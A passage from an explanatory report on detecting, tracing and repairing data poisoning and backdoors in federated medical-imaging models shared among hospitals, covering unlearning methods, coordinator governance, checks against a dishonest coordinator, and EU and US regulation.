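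Abtahi and colleagues label all their MEDLEY configurations as unvalidated. They don't know how many alerts the system would raise, how many would be false, or what it would cost to run. *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY*, the framework's own paper, describes it as a proof of concept. It's worth testing, but a coordinator shouldn't count it as a safeguard yet.

### After an alarm

After an alarm, the coordinator should first freeze the release so that no more hospitals install the suspect version. Hospitals already using it can return to an earlier version if that version passes the test that triggered the alarm.

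The next step is to check the suspect hospital's data pipeline, because an accidental fault is often easy to confirm. Staff there can compare the current software, scanner settings and labelling script with the versions used before the problem began, and look at a sample of the training images. If the images are sideways or the labels belong to other patients, they have found the fault.

If the alarm came from a misdiagnosis and no hospital is under suspicion, the coordinator can use stored updates to narrow the search. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes FLForensics, which saves the shared model and the updates from selected rounds. The coordinator works back through these records from a misclassified input to the participants responsible.

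The idea is easiest to see in a linear model, where the score of an image $x$ is a weighted sum of its features. Hospital $k$'s total effect on the score is then

$$\text{effect}_k = \sum_{t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_{k,t} \cdot x$$

where $\Delta_{k,t}$ is its update in round $t$. Suppose the model misses a collapsed lung on a film that shows the lung edge but no drain. In the earlier example, the updates to the weight on the lung edge were 0.30 from A, 0.30 from B and −0.10 from C. After weighting by patient numbers, A raises the film's score by 0.18 and B by 0.09, while C lowers it by 0.01. C is the only hospital pushing in the wrong direction, but it pushes far too weakly to explain the mistake. If C had sent −3.0, it would have lowered the score by 0.30 and outweighed the other two. Even then, someone would have to look at C's films to find out why.

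The coordinator can also replay a round by averaging the stored updates again without C and testing the result. This is exact for one round. Replaying the whole of training doesn't work, because each stored update was a correction to a model that already included C's influence. Removing C changes the model in every later round, so the old corrections no longer fit. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reports that models rebuilt this way were little better than random guessing.

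Retraining without C gives a more reliable answer, but the new model loses C's honest data. As a control, the coordinator can retrain with C but without another hospital of similar size, as in the benchmark experiments that leave out the attacker. It should repeat both runs with different random starts. If the fault disappears only when C is absent, C is very likely the source.

Rolling back to an earlier version is faster than retraining, but Cao and colleagues point out that the coordinator may not know in which round an attack began. If C's labels were wrong from the start, there is no clean version to return to. The Singapore guide recommends a registry that records each version's code, settings, participants and test results, as well as the version to fall back on. The registry should also show which hospitals have installed each version, since a rollback has to reach every copy.

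All these methods except retraining and rollback need individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

### Storing updates and protecting patients

Keeping every update is cheap. With 10 hospitals, 100 rounds and 100 MB per update, the coordinator needs

$$10 \times 100 \times 100\ \text{MB} = 100{,}000\ \text{MB} = 100\ \text{GB}$$

The shared model from each round adds another 10 GB, and everything fits on an ordinary hard drive. Cao and colleagues needed at most 200 GB in their experiments. The updates for a model with a billion 4-byte parameters would need about 4 TB.

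The greater drawback is the risk to patients' privacy, because a thief could steal 100 updates from each hospital instead of one. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stored updates add a risk if someone breaks into the coordinator's computer after training. Deleting them after a few months would reduce this risk, but if poisoning takes more than a year to detect, as Abtahi and colleagues estimate, the evidence would be gone by then. Withdrawn consent creates a similar problem, because the patient's data also contributed to the archived updates.

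One compromise is to split the archive so that nobody can read it alone. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes Starfish, which divides stored updates between two servers. The servers jointly calculate a repaired model without revealing the updates. This protects patients only if the servers don't collude. In *PDLRecover* (2025), each participant instead calculates its own part of the repair from private information, and nobody sees anyone else's updates.

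Hospitals could also keep their own updates and give the coordinator only a cryptographic fingerprint of each. In an investigation, the fingerprint would show whether a hospital had handed over the original update. But a guilty hospital could claim to have lost the file, so the federation's contract would have to treat a missing update as a reason for exclusion.

### Repairing the model from stored updates

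For a small model, the easiest repair is to retrain it without the faulty data. Training across the two *FedMann* sites took only half an hour, so a faster method would save little time. Large imaging models take much longer to retrain, and every remaining hospital has to take part again.

FedRecover reduces this work by estimating most of the updates that the remaining hospitals would send. The coordinator starts again from the original starting model. In each round, it takes a hospital's stored gradient $\bar g$ and corrects it for the difference between the recovered model $\hat w$ and the original model $\bar w$ from that round:

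$$\hat g = \bar g + H(\hat w - \bar w)$$

$H$ describes how quickly the hospital's gradient changes as the model changes, and the coordinator estimates it from recent rounds. Suppose the stored gradient for one parameter is 3, $H$ is 1.5, and the parameter is 1 in the recovered model but was 2 in the original. The estimated gradient is 3 + 1.5 × (1 − 2) = 1.5. Errors build up, so the hospitals calculate real updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, and in the last 5. The coordinator also asks for a real update whenever an estimate is suspiciously large.

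Cao and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with 100 simulated participants, 40 of them malicious. Before the repair, the backdoor worked on every triggered image. After either FedRecover or full retraining, it worked on only 1%, and the model misread 7% of ordinary images. FedRecover saved participants 88% of the work of retraining.

A hospital federation would save less because it would train for fewer rounds than the digit model, which trained for 2,000. With the same settings and 100 rounds, the hospitals would calculate real updates in 32 rounds, saving at most 68%. With 50 rounds, they would save 46%. Hospitals' updates are probably also harder to estimate, because hospitals often go through all their data in each round, while the participants in the experiment took only one small training step.

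The coordinator could instead continue training the poisoned model on its own clean data. On the digits, this needed about 1,000 clean images to match FedRecover, and it worked much worse when the mix of digits in those images differed from the mix in the participants' data.

### How close unlearning comes to retraining

Federated unlearning removes a participant's influence from a model without full retraining. Much of the research concerns privacy law, since a hospital may leave a federation or a patient may withdraw consent, but the same methods can remove a faulty hospital's influence. *Lethe* (Chen and Shu, 2026) compared twelve of these methods with full retraining on medical images.

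The table shows results for blood cells, divided among 20 simulated participants, and for tissue slides from five real hospitals. The speeds are for blood cells and cover only the removal step.

| Method | Blood cells: accuracy on removed participant (%) | Blood cells: others (%) | Tissue slides: removed hospital (%) | Tissue slides: others (%) | Speed relative to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
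| Full retraining | 40.7 | 60.4 | 78.4 | 68.7 | 1 |
| FedEraser | 44.5 | 65.1 | 68.5 | 71.1 | 0.6 |
| FedRecovery | 42.2 | 61.5 | 74.4 | 69.2 | 14.9 |
| FedQUIT | 35.0 | 61.4 | 75.5 | 69.6 | 24.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 7.3 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 21.9 |

Removing a participant's influence aims to match full retraining without that participant, not to score zero on their images. Gradient ascent trains the model to get those images wrong, and in a test on blood cell images it made the model unusable for all participants. FedEraser recalibrates stored updates with the remaining participants' help, but took longer than retraining. FedRecovery (distinct from FedRecover) subtracts the removed participant's estimated contribution and adds noise. It came close to retraining with far less computation.

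Similar accuracy doesn't prove that a model has forgotten anything. On the task of outlining bowel polyps, a retrained model that had never seen the removed participant's images did almost as well on them as the original model. Chen and Shu also measured how well an attacker could tell which images had been in the training data, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing. On the polyp images, FedEraser scored 0.51 but FedRecovery scored 0.77, so FedRecovery's model still held plenty of information about the removed images.

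Some methods also need the departing hospital's help. Gradient ascent uses its data, and FedQUIT runs on its computers. A hospital that leaves on good terms might agree, but a coordinator can't rely on an attacker to help undo its own poisoning.

In Chen and Shu's tests, backdoors the methods had removed did not return, even with further training. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on everyday photographs and found less consistent results. Success against poison varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack, and when the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer keep the model accurate. These tests assumed that the model's owner had already identified the poisoned images.

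Other recent work tries to make removal less disruptive. *Asynchronous Federated Unlearning with Invariance Calibration for Medical Imaging* (2026) aims to remove one hospital's influence without making the others wait, and reports results comparable to retraining. *PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, 2026) keeps only the most important past updates. In tests on images, handwriting and medical data, it was up to two to three times faster than retraining.

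### Verifying the removal

A hospital that asks the coordinator to remove its data usually has to trust that the coordinator has done so. Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* that a notification or a standard accuracy measure isn't enough to confirm the removal. Goswami's system lets participants check for a fingerprint in the model, and Starfish provides a mathematical limit on how far the repaired model can be from a retrained one.

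If someone knows a backdoor's trigger, testing it on the repaired model is the most direct check. Otherwise, an auditor can run an attack that tries to guess who was in the removed hospital's data. A score near 0.5, about what random guessing would get, is reassuring, but it only means that this attack failed. A score below 0.5 isn't better, because an attacker could reverse the guesses. Chen and Shu count FedQUIT's score of 0.455 on the blood cells as matching retraining, but reversing the guesses would give 0.545, nearly as high as FedEraser's 0.557.

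Full retraining is slower but easier to verify. If the coordinator keeps the new updates, an auditor can average them again, round by round, and confirm that they produce the released model without any updates from the removed hospital. This doesn't prove that the model is clean. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) stresses that retraining fails if some of the poisoned data remain undiscovered, because the new model learns the same backdoor from them. If the outsider who planted records at hospital C also planted some at A, removing C would leave the backdoor in place.

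## Who is responsible for the audit, and who checks the coordinator

A coordinator that scores updates, archives them and repairs faulty models has a lot of power over the hospitals. It sets the alarm thresholds, decides whose update to leave out, and holds most of the evidence if a hospital objects. The hospitals therefore need to agree who will do this work, what that organisation is responsible for, and how they can check what it does.

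### Four possible coordinators

| Coordinator | Access | Incentives | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead hospital | Everyone's updates and its own patients' records | Wants the model it designed to succeed | Contract with the other hospitals, and its duty to its own patients |
| Consortium office | Updates but no records | Depends on the members for money, so may hesitate to exclude a large one | Contract, though the office may have few assets of its own |
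| Vendor | Updates, and often the software at every hospital | Wants to sell the model and keep its customers | Contract, often with a cap on damages, and product law if it sells the model |
| Public agency | Updates, and in some countries a power to inspect records | Has less to gain commercially, but may protect a programme it funded | Public law, which varies by country |

Under European law, most legal duties fall on whoever puts the finished system on the market or into use under its own name. Running the training doesn't by itself give an organisation these duties. If a lead hospital coordinates the training and a vendor sells the result under its own name, the vendor has them, even though the hospital decided which updates to accept. The vendor would need a contract that gives it the audit records.

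A lead hospital has the most medical expertise and can review the images when an alarm goes off, but it would be judging its own updates. Another member could run the audit while the lead hospital runs the training. The main difficulty with a vendor is seeing what it does. Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, whose own platform is described below, point out that the commercial platform Rhino Federated Computing has never published its governance design in a peer-reviewed paper, so outsiders can't verify how it enforces its rules.

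### A framework for academic medical centres

*A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance in Academic Medical Centers* (Bottomly, McWeeney and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement with a lead hospital. It draws on the first year of a prototype network funded by the US National Cancer Institute. The network used NVIDIA's FLARE software, and two members of the team work for NVIDIA.

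One "prime site" sets up the network and is responsible for the shared model, which the site's lead develops. A project administrator runs the network. Each hospital has leads, ordinary members and its own organisation administrator, who protects the hospital's data and systems. A governance committee with representatives from the hospitals approves the network and oversees all its modelling, while security and privacy officers check compliance at each hospital.

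Before a project starts, the committee and the chief information security officer rate its data and its model. Identifiable records, genomes and rare conditions make the data high-risk. A model is high-risk if it is large and complex or directly affects patient care. The two ratings determine the review:

| Data risk | Model risk | What the committee reviews | Security requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
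| High | High | Suitability, performance across hospitals, bias, memorisation, resistance to attack | Vetted administrators, restricted access, and encryption, privacy noise or both |
| High | Low | Memorisation, resistance to attack | Vetted administrators, restricted access |
| Low | High | Suitability, performance across hospitals, bias, resistance to attack | Restricted access, with extra scrutiny of leads and organisation administrators |
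| Low | Low | Expedited review | Restricted access |

Some models are hard to rate for risk. *FedMann*'s model has only 29 parameters, which suggests low risk, but a hospital might use it to decide which cancer patients need extra help, which suggests high risk. Bottomly and colleagues don't explain which rating should apply. The rating matters because the committee reviews bias only when the model risk is high.

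The requirements for the riskiest projects also make auditing harder. FLARE's encryption hides each update from the coordinator, which rules out most of the detectors that score updates. According to NVIDIA's benchmarks, encryption also adds about 20% to training time and makes messages 15 times larger. A committee that requires encryption should decide at the same time which checks will replace the lost detectors.

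The committee reviews a high-risk project in two steps before training. It first checks that the model suits its purpose, using a model card (a standard summary of what a model is for and how it performed), earlier publications, or tests on public or simulated data. It then checks how the training program performs on each hospital's data, whether the program treats groups of patients unequally, how much it memorises, and how well it resists attack. Bottomly and colleagues consider resistance to attack the hardest to assess and suggest staging attacks in FLARE's simulator.

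The security review runs in parallel. It requires a document on the qualifications of the people in each role, the files that set their permissions, and the privacy settings for updates. If the hospitals add privacy noise, they must justify the amount. Bottomly and colleagues suggest trying different amounts on similar public data, then choosing the strongest protection that leaves the model useful.

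After training, the committee repeats the assessments on the finished model. If the model passes, hospitals can use it, with ordinary monitoring afterward. The article doesn't describe what should happen if an update looks suspicious during training, which is when most of the coordinator's alarms would occur.

It does anticipate a dispute over who may change the training program. If the prime site can send new code directly to every hospital, it can fix a fault quickly, but the other hospitals have to run code they haven't checked. If it can't, each hospital's administrator must install the fix, and some may take weeks. Someone who breaks into one hospital's system could also read the code or alter it to attack the model.

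For a consortium, Bottomly and colleagues think the best approach may be a central review led by the hospital with the most experience of AI governance. That hospital may well be the prime site, which would then be certifying its own model. They present the framework as illustrative, not validated. The network was real, but the article doesn't report any project completing the full review, how long a review takes, or any faults a review found.

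### Access rules in the BloodCounts! consortium

BloodCounts! is an international group that studies routine blood tests. Its platform, FLA³, checks whether each hospital still has permission to take part. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform, which the team built because an ethics approval can expire mid-study. If the hospital's computer keeps training after that, it is processing patient data without permission, even though the records never leave the building. In the team's earlier review of 89 federated methods for healthcare, 87 had no way to authenticate the participating computers.

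The platform has three kinds of control. Authentication confirms which institution a computer belongs to, using a digital certificate. Authorisation decides what that institution may do. Accounting records the decision. A hospital $k$ that asks at time $\tau$ to carry out action $a$ in a study gets permission only if every condition holds:

$$\tau < \text{end of study}, \quad k \in \text{members}, \quad \tau < \text{end of } k\text{'s membership}, \quad k\text{'s role allows } a$$

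A participant may train and evaluate the model, but an observer may only evaluate it. The observer role could suit an outside auditor with its own test patients.

The coordinator's software checks the conditions when a hospital connects, when it joins a study, and before averaging in every round. If a hospital's approval ends after round 30, the software automatically leaves its update out of round 31. It also refuses any request with missing information. Zhang and colleagues argue that FLARE lacks this kind of control because it fixes permissions when the network is set up and doesn't end them automatically.

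The team tested the rules with 47 requests, including 19 designed to get around them with missing, malformed or duplicate information. The software made the right decision every time. The team then installed the platform at five institutions in Britain, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. No model has yet been trained across those institutions because live training still needs approvals.

The clinical results come from a simulation with 54,446 blood samples from 25 English donation centres. The model predicted iron deficiency with an average AUC of 0.872, the same as with pooled data and higher than the 0.845 when each centre trained alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that governance doesn't reduce accuracy, which is unsurprising because access rules affect a model only when they exclude a participant.

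FLA³ controls who sends an update but doesn't examine what the update contains. A hospital with valid approval could mislabel every film and still pass all of FLA³'s checks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend adding robust aggregation.

The platform also relies on the coordinator, whose computers make the access decisions and write the log. A digital signature on each entry shows whether someone altered it later, but not whether the coordinator left other entries out. Hospitals could guard against omissions by keeping their own copies of every decision that concerns them and comparing these with the log.

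### How a coordinator can fail

A coordinator can make the same kinds of honest mistakes as a hospital. It might average an old update, use the wrong patient count, send out last week's model, or set a threshold so strict that it excludes a children's hospital in every round. The hospitals may notice only that the model has become worse.

A dishonest coordinator could also target one hospital. *Poison to Detect* (El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, 2026) studies a coordinator that averages the updates properly for most participants but sends one participant a model built only from its own update. The victim thinks this is the shared model and trains it on its own data again. After several rounds, the model has memorised much of that data, and the coordinator can more easily work out whose records were used.

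The team measured this risk with a membership inference attack, where a score of 0.5 means random guessing. On tissue slides, the attack scored 0.75 with an honest coordinator and 0.97 with a dishonest one. On handwritten digits, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.70.

A hospital can run three proposed tests without help from other hospitals. In each test, the hospital adds something to its update that averaging with other updates should weaken. If the addition comes back at nearly full strength, the coordinator has probably not averaged the updates.

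In the first test, the hospital deliberately mislabels a few images from its rarest class and trains as usual. It then compares the two models' accuracy on those wrong labels:

$$\text{drop} = \text{accuracy of its own model} - \text{accuracy of the returned model}$$

Suppose the hospital's own model reproduces 90% of the wrong labels. If the returned model reproduces 10%, the drop is 0.8 and the other hospitals have corrected the error. If it reproduces 88%, the drop is only 0.02, which suggests that the hospital has received its own model back.

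In the second test, the hospital plants a harmless backdoor, such as a white patch in the corner of an image, and checks whether the returned model still responds to it. In the third, the hospital adds a secret pattern of small numbers, called a fingerprint, to its update. With five equally weighted hospitals, an honest average keeps a fifth of the pattern, while a model built from that hospital's update alone keeps all of it.

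El Mestari and colleagues tried the tests on public image collections with five simulated participants, one of them the victim. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Test | Digits | Photographs, 10 classes | Photographs, 100 classes | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Backdoor | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fingerprint | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

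All three tests raised an alarm within one or two rounds. The paper's summary gives F1 scores of up to 0.7, although its detailed results go up to 1.00. Judging by the reported precision and recall, about half the cases involved a dishonest coordinator, so a hospital that raised an alarm every time would score 0.67. The backdoor test scored no higher than that on the digits or the 100-class photographs. With the best threshold for each collection, it was right at least 95% of the time, but a hospital wouldn't know that threshold in advance.

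The tests work less well when the coordinator targets several hospitals together, because their updates dilute one another. With three victims among seven participants, the fingerprint test detected the attack only on the digits, and only in round 8. The wrong-label test still detected it in the first round on four collections but took ten rounds on the tissue slides.

Weighting by patient numbers could also cause false alarms. In the chest-drain example, hospital A has 60% of the patients, so a correctly weighted average would keep 60% of its fingerprint. With a threshold designed for five equal hospitals, an honest coordinator would be flagged in every round.

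A hospital that runs the first or second test is poisoning its own update, so a robust aggregation rule might exclude that update. The harm to the model is small if few hospitals do this. With 20 participants, one tester had no visible effect on the tissue-slide model, but ten testers that each mislabelled 35% of their rarest class reduced its accuracy by about two percentage points. But in a hospital, the rarest class may be the cancer that doctors most need the model to detect. The fingerprint is safer because it doesn't train the model on false information about patients.

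El Mestari and colleagues assume that participants can't talk to one another, but hospitals can. If they should all receive the same model, they could compare checksums of their copies by email, much as the Armadillo paper suggests. Matching checksums don't prove that the average is right, so the hospitals would also need either cryptographic proofs from the coordinator or an outsider to recompute some rounds from stored updates.

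### What European and American law requires

The EU's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside body, as most diagnostic software does. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, this includes resilience to errors and faults, as well as measures against data and model poisoning.

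The Act defines model poisoning more narrowly than researchers do, as tampering with pre-trained components such as the model from which training starts. The definition doesn't mention updates. The same paragraph concerns attacks by "unauthorised third parties", but a member hospital is authorised to take part. A hospital that altered its own update might therefore fall outside this wording, though the general duty to withstand errors and faults would probably still apply. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) aims to narrow this kind of gap between legal terms and machine-learning research.

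These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them by a year to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. Manufacturers therefore have no official standard for how well a system must resist poisoning. In the meantime, they must follow the existing medical device rules, which require risk management and information security for software.

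| Date | What changes in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law can replace some AI Act duties |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties, including Article 15, begin to apply to medical devices |
| 26 March 2029 | Researchers and companies can apply for most types of health data through the European Health Data Space |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |
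| 26 March 2031 | The Health Data Space extends to genomic and some other data |

A system already on the market before August 2028 has to comply only if its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. The Act also exempts systems developed solely for research, so many federations are exempt until a hospital starts using the model on patients. The July regulation kept medical devices under the full high-risk rules. The duties could change again, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise both the medical device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws.

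The European Union's July regulation requires the company or hospital that releases the system to have a written agreement with suppliers of models, components and services. The agreement must cover the information and technical access needed to meet these duties. It's unclear whether a hospital that supplies only updates counts as a supplier, but putting audit access in its contract would avoid the question.

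Whether an update is personal data depends on whether someone could reasonably use it to identify a patient. The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 says that trained models are not always anonymous and calls for a case-by-case assessment. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. Neither addressed federated updates, but by the same reasoning an update from a large imaging model could be anonymous to the coordinator, while one from a text model that memorises records might not be. A federation has to test this for its own model and keep the results.

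Whether a model update counts as personal data will matter more under the European Health Data Space (Regulation 2025/327, adopted in 2025). Approved users will work with health data inside a secure computing environment and may take out only non-personal data. If hospitals trained a model there, they couldn't send out an update that counts as personal data.

In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review significant changes to a device. The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, lets a manufacturer get approval for planned changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their risks. A federation that wants to retrain its model every year could include in the plan its release tests and its rules for rejecting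 updates. A plan written for ten named hospitals might not cover an eleventh with very different patients.

### Does privacy law prevent a poisoning audit?

Abtahi and colleagues expect long delays before anyone notices poisoning, and they partly blame privacy rules. If people with scripted histories posed as patients at several hospitals, each hospital might see only a few odd visits, and someone would have to link the records to see that the stories match.

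Bottomly and colleagues think instead that hospitals often adopt overly restrictive policies because they don't understand the alternatives to sharing data. The July regulation partly supports this view. Its new Article 4a lets providers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Other parties may not access the data, but a hospital can still count errors by group on its own computers and send out only the totals.

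Most of the audits in the earlier sections work this way, so privacy law is rarely a good reason to skip them. A hospital can inspect its own films, rerun its labelling script, or let an authorised inspector check a sample on site. The law is an obstacle when an audit needs to link individual patients across hospitals. Article 4a doesn't remove that obstacle, because it covers bias, not poisoning.

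Under FLA³'s rules, a hospital cannot train or evaluate models after a study's approval expires. If doctors discovered a backdoor six months later, the software would block the tests needed to investigate it. The hospitals should include later investigations in the original ethics application and ask for an approval period that covers them.

### What an audit agreement has to settle

The hospitals should agree on alarm thresholds before training starts, ideally expressed as a false-alarm rate, and provide enough staff to investigate the alarms. The coordinator shouldn't be able to change a threshold alone. If the hospitals want to keep the thresholds secret from attackers, an outside auditor can hold a sealed copy and later confirm that the coordinator used them.

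A hospital that triggers an alarm needs to know which check it failed and how long it has to reply. Ten working days might be reasonable for a model that trains once a month but far too long for one that completes a round every ten minutes. In a fast federation, the coordinator could pause training until the hospital replies. The agreement should also name someone to reply other than the person running the training.

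Excluding a hospital should require stronger evidence than raising an alarm. The coordinator could leave out a single update on its own, but a panel should decide whether to remove a hospital. Neither the accused hospital nor the coordinator should vote. If one of three hospitals is the coordinator, this could leave only one voter, so small federations need panel members from outside. The agreement should also state whether an excluded hospital can keep using the shared model and what it must do to return.

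Checks on the coordinator need similar rules. If hospitals may add fingerprints to their updates, they should register the fingerprints with the outside auditor, who can then tell a test from an attack. Telling the coordinator in advance would undermine the test, because the coordinator could behave honestly only for that round.

The agreement must set how long the coordinator keeps updates, who can open the archive, and what happens when a hospital leaves. Since poisoning may take more than a year to detect, a federation could keep updates for two years and require two organisations to unlock the archive together. The rule is stricter for sensitive data that a hospital has used under Article 4a, which the hospital must delete once it has corrected the bias.

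Finally, the hospitals have to agree who tells whom about a fault, and how quickly. Every hospital that uses the model should be told at once, including any that joined after training. The law sets some deadlines. Under the EU's data-protection rules, unauthorised changes to personal data count as a breach, so if an employee secretly relabels patients' scans, the hospital may have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of finding out. A device manufacturer has at most 15 days to report a serious incident in the EU, and less after a death. If the coordinator waits ten days for a hospital's reply before telling the manufacturer, most of those 15 days will be gone.
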